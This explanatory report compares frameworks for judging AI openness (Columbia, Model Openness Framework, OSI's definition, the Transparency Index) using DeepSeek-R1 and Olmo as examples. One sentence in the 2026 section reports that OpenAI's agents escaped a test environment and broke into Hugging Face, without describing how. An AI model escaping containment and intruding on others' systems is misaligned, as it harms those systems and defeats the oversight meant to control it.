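# The Columbia Convening's AI openness framework compared with other definitions of open AI

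## What the Columbia framework describes, and what it declines to decide

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people outside the organisation that built a system can obtain, study, change and share its parts. The question arises mainly for foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights (also called parameters), the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, even if its developer withholds other parts. Developers often call such releases "open source", but that label is in dispute.

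Several groups have tried to define open AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and the Linux Foundation have each written tests that a release passes or fails. A Stanford-led team scores developers on how much they disclose. The Columbia framework, written in 2024 by a group that Mozilla and Columbia University had brought together, instead lists the parts of an AI system that a developer can open. It leaves others to decide which parts a developer must open.

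### Why the software definition does not fit

In ordinary software, the source is easy to identify. It is the code that a programmer writes and a compiler turns into a program a machine can run, and other programmers need it to understand or change the program. Once the code is public, making the software open mostly requires an open licence, which lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose.

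A foundation model has no single counterpart to source code. Its developer assembles a dataset, writes code to run the training, and gets weights at the end. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the paper that came out of the Columbia meeting, records two views among developers about which of these is the source. Some regard training as the equivalent of compilation, which makes the dataset the source. Others point out that people routinely fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) without seeing the original data, so the weights are what someone would work from to change it.

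Neither a model's weights nor its training data is quite equivalent to source code. If some of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or the people it came from withdraw their consent, there is no simple way to remove that material from the weights. The developer has to retrain the model, which an outsider with only the weights cannot do. But the dataset alone is not enough to reproduce the model either. For this reason, the OECD's *AI openness* treats "open source" as a software term that only partly fits AI, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, propose replacing it with "open spectrum AI".

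On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening to discuss this problem. More than 40 people attended from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups. They disagreed about why openness matters. According to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), some valued it for its own sake and others as a means to ends such as competition or the detection of privacy harms. A technical summary followed in March and the paper in May.

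### The stack, from chips to chat window

The framework starts with the model. Basdevant and colleagues divide what goes into one under three headings, and call the result the model stack:

- **Datasets:** the pre-training data (often a very large snapshot of the web), the smaller sets for fine-tuning, the preference data in which people or models rank possible answers, and the test data for evaluation.
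- **Code:** the programs that clean the data, train the model, fine-tune it, evaluate it and run it, along with the supporting libraries and the model's architecture.
- **Weights:** the base weights that come out of pre-training, the checkpoints (copies of the weights that a developer saves part-way through training), the versions adapted to particular tasks, and compressed versions.

Each entry is a component, something a developer can release or withhold separately. Not every model has all of them, since some developers never collect preference data, for instance.

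The system stack adds the components around a model that make it a product. The infrastructure below the model consists of chips, drivers, compilers, storage and general machine learning software frameworks. The user-facing layer above it includes the interface, output settings, usage logs and the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator adds to every conversation). The framework takes the distinction between model and system from the European Union's AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

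Three attributes, documentation, licensing and safeguards, apply across all the components. For example, a set of weights that anyone can download is a component, and the licence on it is an attribute. If the developer replaces a licence that allows any use with one that forbids commercial use, the attribute changes but the weights remain equally available. People who say "open weights" may mean that the weights can be downloaded or that the licence is permissive, and conflating the two causes much confusion.

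The distinction between components and attributes was a late addition, and it is not applied consistently. The March summary, *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (Marda, 2024), still listed guardrails as artefacts beside code, datasets and weights. The May paper moved them to the attributes, a change that the Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* singled out for approval. But the May paper's list of safeguards still includes "aligned weights", which a developer has trained further to refuse certain requests and which are plainly a component as well. System prompts also appear twice, once as part of the product and once as a safeguard. These overlaps do little harm in a descriptive list, but they would matter more if somebody had to count the items.

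### Describing openness without setting a bar

Basdevant and colleagues wrote a descriptive framework, which records what a developer has opened, rather than a normative one, which sets out what a developer must open to earn a label. Their paper "intentionally does not present a definitive list of requirements" because people hope to get many different benefits from openness, and a release that does little for one may do a lot for another. The paper lists 15 of these benefits without ranking them, including reproducible research and teaching, cheaper public procurement, less dependence on one vendor, better tools for regulators, more competition, and recourse for people harmed by automated decisions.

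Different benefits also depend on different parts of the stack. Researchers can look for bias and hate speech in open pre-training data, and they can use checkpoints to study how abilities develop during training. Marda adds that some benefits appear only when a developer opens several components together. Reproducing research, for example, may take code, data and weights. Neither document has a full table matching each benefit to the smallest set of components that delivers it. Marda reports that participants asked for such a guide, and the May paper leaves the minimum for reproducibility as a question for later work.

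Earlier writers had mostly tried to place a whole release on one scale, and the Columbia paper sorts their efforts into gradients, scores and binary approaches. A gradient ranks systems from less to more open. In 2023, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, described one with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A score awards points out of a total, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. A binary approach classifies a system as either open or not, and the paper's main example is the definition that OSI was then drafting. These categories are useful but rough, because the binary group also includes the Model Openness Framework, which has three classes, and several model releases that do not define anything. In these terms, the Columbia framework is a set of separate gradients, one for each component, with no overall score.

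### Safety as a matter for systems

Basdevant and colleagues hold that nobody can settle whether AI is safe by examining a model alone. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people deploy a model, because the model lacks the context to judge misuse. A bank's own staff and a fraudster could both request a persuasive email from the bank, and their requests may be identical. A company that runs a chatbot can do more than the model to prevent misuse, since it can add a moderation filter, keep logs and suspend accounts. An open *system* may therefore contain protections and dangers that the open *model* inside it does not.

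This seems right about where harm arises, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because that developer will not control the systems other people build with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave off the filter or remove the safety training with a little further training. An appendix to the paper lists the removal of guardrails from public weights among the unresolved questions. One partial answer from the convening was to compare marginal risk, the danger an open release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. This is a good way to frame the question, but the answer would still depend on the model.

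### Two releases on the map

The framework is easiest to judge when applied to specific models, here DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek (2025) announced it as a "fully open-source model". Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, dates from December 2025 and is part of the OLMo series made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ai2's *Olmo 3* presents the whole family as an attempt to publish the "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and checkpoint on the way to the finished model.

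The table places R1 and Olmo on the stack. The R1 column draws on DeepSeek's announcement and on the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public catalogue that reviews releases component by component. The Olmo column draws on Ai2's release page and on the technical report *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025). Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads.

| Part of the stack | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
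|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Withheld; DeepSeek gives only a size (14.8 trillion tokens) and the languages (Chinese and English) | Public: about 5.5 trillion tokens, plus the datasets for two later stages of base training |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Withheld; DeepSeek mentions 1.5 million instances | Public, with a dataset for each step |
| Data-processing code | None announced | Public, including the tools for removing duplicates |
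| Training code | None in R1's repository | Public, for base training and for later steps |
| Evaluation code | None announced | Public, with a tool for finding test questions in training data |
| Base weights | Public (DeepSeek-V3-Base) | Public (Olmo-3-1125-32B) |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None announced | Public for base training |
| Final weights | Public, with six smaller "distilled" models | Public |
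| Licence on final weights | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Documentation | Technical report | Technical report; training logs for the Olmo 3 32B models |
| Hosted version | Website and paid interface for programmers | Public demo, and access through partner companies |

The two releases look much the same in the rows for finished weights and licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 are both standard open-source licences that permit commercial use. (The European Open Source AI Index lists a "DeepSeek License Agreement" for R1 instead. DeepSeek's announcement describes the MIT licence as an update, so the index may still show the older terms.) The releases differ in the rows above, because Ai2 published its process as well as the results, while DeepSeek published only the results. Ettinger and colleagues released the exact data mix used for base training and the larger pool they drew it from, which contains 9 trillion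 tokens for pre-training alone.

With R1's weights, a company can run a capable model on its own machines, adapt it and stop paying a supplier. But a researcher needs more than the weights to find out whether R1 scored well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Ettinger and colleagues raise this problem about research on open-weight models, and the data they released lets others check Olmo for it. The data also lets a reader trace a passage of the model's reasoning back to training documents. Ai2 has continued to release training data. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five small models with their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

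DeepSeek's six distilled models fit the framework badly. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on R1's output, but the nearest heading is compressed weights, where the framework's examples are ways of shrinking a model after training. The documentation row is a bigger problem because both releases have a technical report, so a quick reader would mark both as documented, but only Ai2's documents identify the data, which they do at length. The framework has finer headings for this, such as data provenance and data quality checks, and the comparison is fair only if the reader uses them.

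Little is released from the outer layers of the system stack. Neither developer can open the design of the chips it trained on. Ettinger and colleagues report using a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors for about 56 days for the original Olmo 3 Think 32B, and this information counts as documentation in the framework. At the top of the stack, each hosted service can have its own filters and instructions, which are not included in the download.

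### What changed in 2026

A revised version, with Camille François of Columbia now named first, appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Its new title was "Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence", but the authors still do not say what open-source AI is. In a passage reprinted by The Living Library, they repeat almost word for word that they offer no definitive list of requirements. They now emphasize "shared nomenclature", meaning common terms for researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society, whereas in 2024 they wrote more loosely of shared understandings and norms. They also add a caveat that the term "AI" has critics.

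Other differences are of emphasis. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), the institute's own summary, lists governance with data, code, weights and documentation among the things that can be more or less open. The 2024 diagram had no governance heading, though it already included rules for acceptable use and channels for complaints under safeguards. In Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), one of the co-authors writes that the framework treats openness as a gradient instead of a binary. The 2024 paper surveyed gradients, scores and binaries without choosing one, though its description of releasing each component "more or less openly" also suggests a gradient.

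The circumstances had changed more than the text. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the intrusion after closed American models could not help. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models in response. A legislator in that debate might want to know what counts as an open model.

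### Does a map without a threshold help?

The framework does not settle that legislator's question, or a buyer's question about whether DeepSeek may call R1 "fully open-source." Even a completed table gives no verdict, because that would require a rule about which empty rows are disqualifying. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has such a rule and argues for it from the four freedoms of open-source software: to use, study, modify and share. The title of its September 2026 post, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, summarizes its position. Because the Columbia framework never rules out a label, it poses little threat to developers who benefit from a vague one.

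The Columbia framework is meant to supply terms that other people can use to set the rule. In the Mozilla post, a co-author calls it a common vocabulary for weighing trade-offs case by case. The 2024 paper offers some evidence that this works. It lays the Model Openness Framework over its own diagram as a normative layer and notes that OSI's draft definition drew on 11 of the same components. Some readers preferred this approach, including Downes, who writes on education and technology and welcomed a paper that, unlike OSI, endorsed no single view.

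The reply is good but incomplete, and the framework is a little less neutral than it sounds. Basdevant and colleagues limit it to systems whose weights can at least be downloaded, which sets a kind of minimum. They also list as a point of agreement that open weights do not necessarily mean open source. This makes DeepSeek's label questionable but doesn't establish what DeepSeek would have to add.

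The list of authors may help explain why the paper stops there. The 2024 authors include Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of OSI, which had declared in July 2023 that the licence on Meta's Llama 2 model was not open source. They also include Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, Nathan Lambert of Ai2, who is also an author of the Olmo 3 report, and Kapoor, a co-author of the Transparency Index. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote one of the sharper critiques of "open" AI, attended the convening but is not an author. It is hard to see what threshold LeCun and Maffulli could both have accepted in 2024, but they could agree on a list of parts. This is a guess from the names. The authors give the variety of benefits as their reason, and both explanations could be true.

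When Mozilla later wanted a verdict on sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it used OSI's definition. None of the releases came with the account of training data that OSI requires, so all sixteen received the same clear verdict. To see how they differ, a reader would have to look at their components.

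## Two pass-or-fail standards: the Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition

A list of components becomes a test when someone decides which ones a developer must release and on what terms. The Linux Foundation and OSI both did this in 2024, and their tests are related. Basdevant and colleagues report in Appendix III of the Columbia paper that OSI's draft version 0.0.8, of April 2024, attached licensing requirements to 11 components of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. The appendix also includes their overlay of that framework.

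The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s draft 0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition had 11 required items, but only six match components on the Linux Foundation's list: four kinds of code, the model's architecture and its weights. The other five were for information, mostly about the training data, such as where it came from and how the developer cleaned it. The datasets themselves were optional. OSI took the code and model requirements from the Linux Foundation's list but wrote its own rule for data, which became the most disputed part of the final definition.

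### Completeness and openness

White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, complain that people use "open" to describe a component's licence, its availability and its thoroughness. They reserve the word for components with an open licence, and use "completeness" for how many of the components made in developing a model are released. A company that publishes only its model's weights, under the MIT licence, has made an open but very incomplete release.

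The framework sorts 17 components, a few of them optional, into three classes. Each class includes everything in the one before it:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card (a short guide to the model's uses and limits) and a data card (a summary of the training data).
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** the code for training, testing, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries.
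- **Class I, Open Science:** the training datasets, the code that processed them, intermediate checkpoints and a detailed research paper.

*MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a slide deck by a chair of the group behind the framework, matches each class to what a user can do with it. Class III lets a user build a product or fine-tune the model. Class II also lets them check the developer's benchmark claims, and Class I lets an outsider audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model.

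A release qualifies for a class only if every required component has an acceptable open licence. White and colleagues take this rule from open-source software, where one essential part under a restrictive licence disqualifies the whole program. The rule also works well for AI, because a model whose weights are licensed only for approved uses is limited to those uses, even if its code is free for any use. The multilingual model BLOOM fails because its licence restricts what people may do with it. White and colleagues call it "source-available", although it counts as open on Solaiman's gradient.

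The effect of a restrictive licence on a release's class depends on which component it covers. A release with a restrictive licence on its training code drops to Class III, which does not require that code, but one with the same licence on its weights does not qualify for any class.

The exception is training datasets, which White and colleagues accept in Class I under any licence or none. This is sensible, since developers rarely own the web pages they train on, but it fits badly with the rest of the framework. In their list of limitations, they write that data must have an open licence, and Le Hors's slides apply the open-licence rule to every component without mentioning an exception.

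White and colleagues also deny that the three classes form a gradient of openness. In their view, a Class I release is more complete than a Class III release but no more open, because both have passed the same licence test. This helps explain why the Columbia paper could classify a three-class scheme as a binary approach. The distinction between completeness and openness is useful, but White and colleagues do not always keep to it. Elsewhere they refer to "increasing degrees of openness".

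White and colleagues regard model weights as data, and warn that most permissive software licences do not address the right to modify and redistribute weights. They prefer a data licence but accept software licences. The Linux Foundation has since produced OpenMDW, a licence for models. The abstract of a later version of *The Model Openness Framework* describes it as the first permissive open licence of its kind. Nvidia has adopted OpenMDW for several model families, according to *AI Openness* (2026), a report from OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology.

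### How a model gets its class

Developers assign the classes to their own models, usually with a public website called the Model Openness Tool. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, launched the site in beta. Le Hors was still demonstrating it in May 2026 as a way to counter open-washing, which means presenting a system as open while withholding what others need to inspect or reuse it.

The person submitting a model fills in its details and picks a licence for each component from a menu. If a licence is left blank, the tool treats that component as unreleased. The tool then works out the model's class and creates a catalogue page, which lists each component as released with a valid licence, released with an invalid one, or unreleased. The developer can then display a badge. For example, one proposed edit on Hugging Face adds a Class I badge to a model's page that links to the tool's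 record.

The Model Openness Framework relies on the community for auditing. Anyone who thinks a developer has misdescribed a model can report an error or file a dispute, and White and colleagues expect the risk to a developer's reputation to discourage false claims. That may work for famous models, which many people examine, but it is less reassuring for obscure ones. Nor can readers tell from a list of licences whether a data card contains anything useful.

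### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI released version 1.0 of its definition in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. Nobody can study or modify a system without the right materials, so the developer must also supply the "preferred form" for making modifications. In software that means source code. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative requires three things:

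- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover all the data, including any the developer cannot share, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it.
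- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences.
- **Parameters:** the weights, under OSI-approved terms. OSI writes "terms" because it is not yet clear what legal mechanism applies to weights.

These requirements also apply when a developer releases only a model or only its weights. OSI requires "Open Source weights" to come with the data information and code used to produce them, so weights released alone don't qualify, however permissive their licence.

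The component checklist was part of the Definition in draft 0.0.8, but for version 1.0 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) moved it to a separate page and warned that it is "not an operating manual". Its data rows now use the Linux Foundation's names: datasets, research paper, technical report and data card. A developer who releases the datasets should satisfy the data requirement. Without them, a reviewer has to judge whether the documents contain enough information, and OSI lists this as a known weakness.

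Volunteers tested existing models against the Definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, five passed: Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, Ai2's OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their legal terms changed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

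Falcon's changing assessment shows how much judgement the test takes. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, an Open Source Initiative post about draft 0.0.8, included Falcon among the models that would fail even with a better licence, because its developer had not shared the data information. In the later list, Falcon's licence was the only obstacle to passing.

OSI says that these results are not certifications. It will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it reviews software licences but not software projects. A programmer can mostly establish that software is open source by choosing an approved licence, but a model developer must also show that a description of several trillion tokens of training data is good enough, with no authority to confirm it.

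### Where the two tests part

OSI's checklist describes the Definition as a bar laid across the Linux Foundation's three classes. The bar is rather crooked:

| Component | First class to require it | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Class III | Required |
| Technical report and data card | Class III | Can supply the data information |
| Evaluation results and model card | Class III | Optional |
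| Code for training and running the model | Class II | Required |
| Evaluation code and data | Class II | Optional |
| Data-processing code | Class I | Required |
| Training datasets | Class I | A detailed description can replace them |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Class I | Optional |

A Class III release can therefore fail to meet OSI's Definition because it lacks training code. Conversely, a hospital that trains a model on patient records can meet the Definition by describing the records in detail, but it cannot reach Class I without publishing them. A release could also meet the Definition without qualifying for any class, because Class III requires a model card and evaluation results and the Definition does not. That case is mostly theoretical, since developers tend to publish their evaluation results.

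The two example releases get these verdicts. Some are published, and others follow from applying the rules to what the developers have released:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class III (published) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B: probably Class I (inferred) |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails (published, though not by OSI as a formal ruling) | First OLMo: passed OSI's trial (published). Olmo 3.1 Think 32B: should pass (inferred) |

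Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?* takes R1's Class III result from the Model Openness Tool. The result looks generous, because Class III requires a data card and DeepSeek gives only the size of its pre-training data and two languages it includes. White and colleagues only recommend what a data card should contain, so a lenient reviewer could accept this description.

OSI's test is stricter, and R1 fails it because it lacks both adequate data information and training code, though either gap alone would be enough. OpenUK also lists R1 among the models that do not meet the Definition. DeepSeek has released a good deal of infrastructure software, including a file system and a library for communication between processors, but a contributor to OSI's discussion forum who welcomed those releases still wrote that R1 "is not Open Source AI". Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing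 for the European Open Source AI Index, called the DeepSeek models open weights "at best".

OLMo is easier to assess. OSI's trial used an early version, which came with three trillion tokens of training data, the code that produced the data, training code, weights and logs, according to AI2's *Open Language Model*. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B comes with the same kinds of material. White and colleagues also require the optimiser state, a record that lets training resume from a checkpoint, where it applies, so a strict reviewer would still have to look for it before awarding Class I.

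### The dispute over training data

Critics of the Definition think OSI gave up the most important component, the training data. Without it, they argue, nobody can fully reproduce a model or properly check it for bias and security problems. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, would call a system nonfree even if its developer had a good reason to withhold training data, such as medical privacy. Using such a system might still be ethically excusable, the foundation says in a passage reproduced in an OSPO Alliance (2025) slide deck. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another free-software group, did not yet know whether only public training sets can respect users' rights, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

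OSI first replies that people modify a model from its weights, so the training data is not source code. Participants in OSI's drafting process also ranked training code and information about the data above the datasets. This is the weaker part of OSI's case, because the same reasoning would also rule out some of what OSI requires. Developers have made thousands of variants of Llama without its training code or data-processing code, so if common practice decides what people need, OSI should not require that code either. The OSPO Alliance's slides also record the opposite complaint, that the Definition is too strict.

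The legal reply is stronger. EleutherAI's dataset the Pile, which Pythia's developers used, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. OSI says that sharing it appears to be legal in Japan and that its status in the European Union is unclear. If open-source status depended on the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and a model and every product built on it could lose that status if a court ordered the data offline. OSI thought that Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo, had the same legal uncertainties. It also pointed to federated learning, a method of training across many separate devices or institutions that never creates a single dataset to release.

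Privacy rules may also allow developers to train on medical records but not to publish them, and some Indigenous communities protect their knowledge in ways that do not fit open licences. In OSI's view, requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers trained on any data they could lawfully get. The requirement could also expose developers who comply to more legal risk, since publishing a dataset makes it easier for copyright holders to sue.

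During drafting, some people suggested that developers replace unshareable data with synthetic (computer-generated) data. OSI rejected this as expensive and untested at scale, and settled on four categories of data: shareable, public, for sale and unshareable. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on and say where to find data that is public or for sale. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as personal records, in enough detail that another hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

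Data information helps people rebuild a system more than it helps them audit one. In the hospital example, a second hospital could use the description to build a similar model, but it could not find out whether the first model had memorised a particular patient's record or had seen the test questions in training.

OSI says in its FAQ that developers must share open data, but version 1.0 of the Definition requires only a description of the data and a list of where to obtain it. A developer who could lawfully publish a dataset might read the text as permission to withhold it. The legal argument justifies an exception only for data that cannot be shared.

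### The Definition's standing in 2026

OpenUK wrote in the summary of its July 2026 report that the Definition "did not gain support". It counts 25 organisations and 170 individuals as endorsers, including Mozilla and the software company SUSE but hardly any developers. Many of the endorsers had helped to write the Definition. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the Open Weights Alliance offered an alternative that guarantees only the freedoms to use and share. OpenUK prefers approaches that assess components separately. It includes the Model Openness Framework among them and treats openness under that framework as a matter of degree, a reading that White and colleagues reject.

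Other groups were more favorable. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls the text sufficient for the main real-world cases but acknowledges that parts need more work. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* credits OSI with building on the component lists of the Linux Foundation and Mozilla.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is more hopeful in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), though it does not claim that developers have adopted the Definition. As evidence of progress, it reports that half of the ten most used open models in Mozilla's survey have OSI-approved licences. It concedes that this does not mean they meet the Definition.

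The Definition has had more success with governments. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding vocabulary for open AI, which OSI had helped to draft over three months. The vocabulary's description of data information follows OSI's wording closely. But the ministers describe openness as a spectrum with four labels. "Weights Available AI" has restrictions on use, "Open Weights AI" has an open-source licence, "Open Source AI" adds training code and data, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no gaps in the data. R1 appears to fit "Open Weights AI". Olmo 3.1 Think 32B would fit "Open Source AI with Open Data" if the licences on its datasets qualify.

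For plain "Open Source AI", the ministers accept a description in place of data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own rule allows. The narrower rule closes most of the gap that critics complained about and keeps the exception for the hospital. OSI has not yet added it to the Definition, but has set up a fellowship to build consensus on what an AI system needs to be called open source.

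## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring disclosure instead of access

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main model. A closed model can score higher than an open one. The index also covers companies that keep their models on their own servers. The Linux Foundation and OSI standards are little help in comparing those companies because both test releases.

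*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between transparency and openness, terms that people often use interchangeably. It defines transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the model's weights.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers, who come mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, score each company on 100 indicators worth one point each. The 2025 indicators fall into three groups:

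- **Upstream (34):** what goes into the model, including training data, the people paid to write or label it, computing power, code and cost.
- **Model (30):** the model's design, abilities and risks, and how the developer tested and released it.
- **Downstream (36):** what happens after release, including who uses the model, under which rules, and how the developer deals with misuse.

Each indicator comes with a sample answer and notes on what earns the point. For data size, a developer must state how much of each type of data it trained on, to at least one significant figure. Data that the developer collected but did not use doesn't count. The sample answer is three trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

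Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave DeepSeek this point for R1 in its scorecard, the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The scorers combined DeepSeek's published total for the base model with the roughly 4 billion tokens they could work out for R1's fine-tuning samples. DeepSeek missed the next point, for the mix of languages, because it gives no percentages. That point requires a percentage for every language that makes up at least 1% of the data.

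Another indicator, data replicability, draws on OSI's Definition. The developer must list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and where to get it, but need not add the full description that OSI also requires. DeepSeek did not meet even this easier requirement, which fits with R1's failure under the Definition.

A company can also earn some points by explaining why it has no answer. For example, if it rents its computing power and doesn't know how much energy the training used, it can earn the energy point by stating what information it lacks and why. This is fair to smaller developers, but it means two companies with the same score may have published different amounts of information.

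### Why the average fell in 2025

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information on 10 companies and let them contest their scores. The mean was 37 and the highest score was 54. In May 2024 they asked companies to submit reports instead, and 14 did. The mean rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. Much of the gain came from the reports, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

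The third edition, from December 2025, is still the latest. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. For six more, the researchers compiled reports from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The final mean score was 40.69.

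The two editions measured different things, so the fall from 58 to 41 does not necessarily mean that companies became much less transparent. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as general as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

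The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined the Index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Going by the published scores and changes, the nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, down from about 55 in 2024. That is a fall of around six points rather than 17, and the stricter indicators could account for some of it.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop matters because a company that writes its own report can disclose information that researchers wouldn't find on its website.

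Some of the decline, though, came from companies disclosing less. On indicators that had not changed, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18, partly because its main model in the earlier edition had public weights and its 2025 model, Medium 3, did not.

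Wan and colleagues expected scores for training data to rise from 2026, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. There has been no new edition of the index, so nobody has yet checked this expectation with the same indicators.

### Open weights without much disclosure

The 2025 scores show how loosely openness and transparency are connected:

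| Company and model | Weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
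| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The five companies with open weights average 50.0, and the eight with closed weights average 34.9. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it. The correlation depends heavily on IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average 30. Without IBM, the average for open weights drops to about 39. The median is lower for companies with open weights (32) than for those with closed weights (37).

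The clearest contrast is between DeepSeek and Writer. DeepSeek scored 32, even though anyone can download R1. Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of Palmyra X5, which it sells access to through an API. Writer earned every point for disclosing computing power, including energy and water use, and said its model cost about $7–8 million. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for computing power, but none for disclosing how people use R1, what effects the model has, or how the company monitors it after release.

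Part of this 40-point gap may come from who prepared each company's report. Writer prepared its own, while DeepSeek only commented on one that the researchers had compiled. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that prepared their own reports earned the point. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also prepared its own report and scored 31.

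The type of customer may matter more than the type of release. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, and so want to know about its training data and testing. But Amazon, which also sells its models mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

Ai2, the maker of OLMo, is not among the 13 because the researchers exclude non-profit and academic developers. Given how much Ai2 has published, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B would probably do well on the upstream indicators but worse on the downstream ones, many of which are written for companies with customers. Ai2's absence also limits what the Index can show about openness, because all five companies in the open group are there for releasing weights, and their scores are weak evidence about developers who release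 their training data too.

### The Index beside the Columbia framework

The Index and the Columbia framework cover much of the same ground, but the framework starts from what outsiders can obtain and the Index from what they can read:

| Subject | Columbia framework | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Datasets are components; their origin and contents are documentation | Points for naming the main sources, size, languages and subjects |
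| Weights | Separate entries for base, intermediate, adapted and compressed weights | One point for releasing the main model's weights |
| Licence | An attribute of each component | One point for publishing the terms of use |
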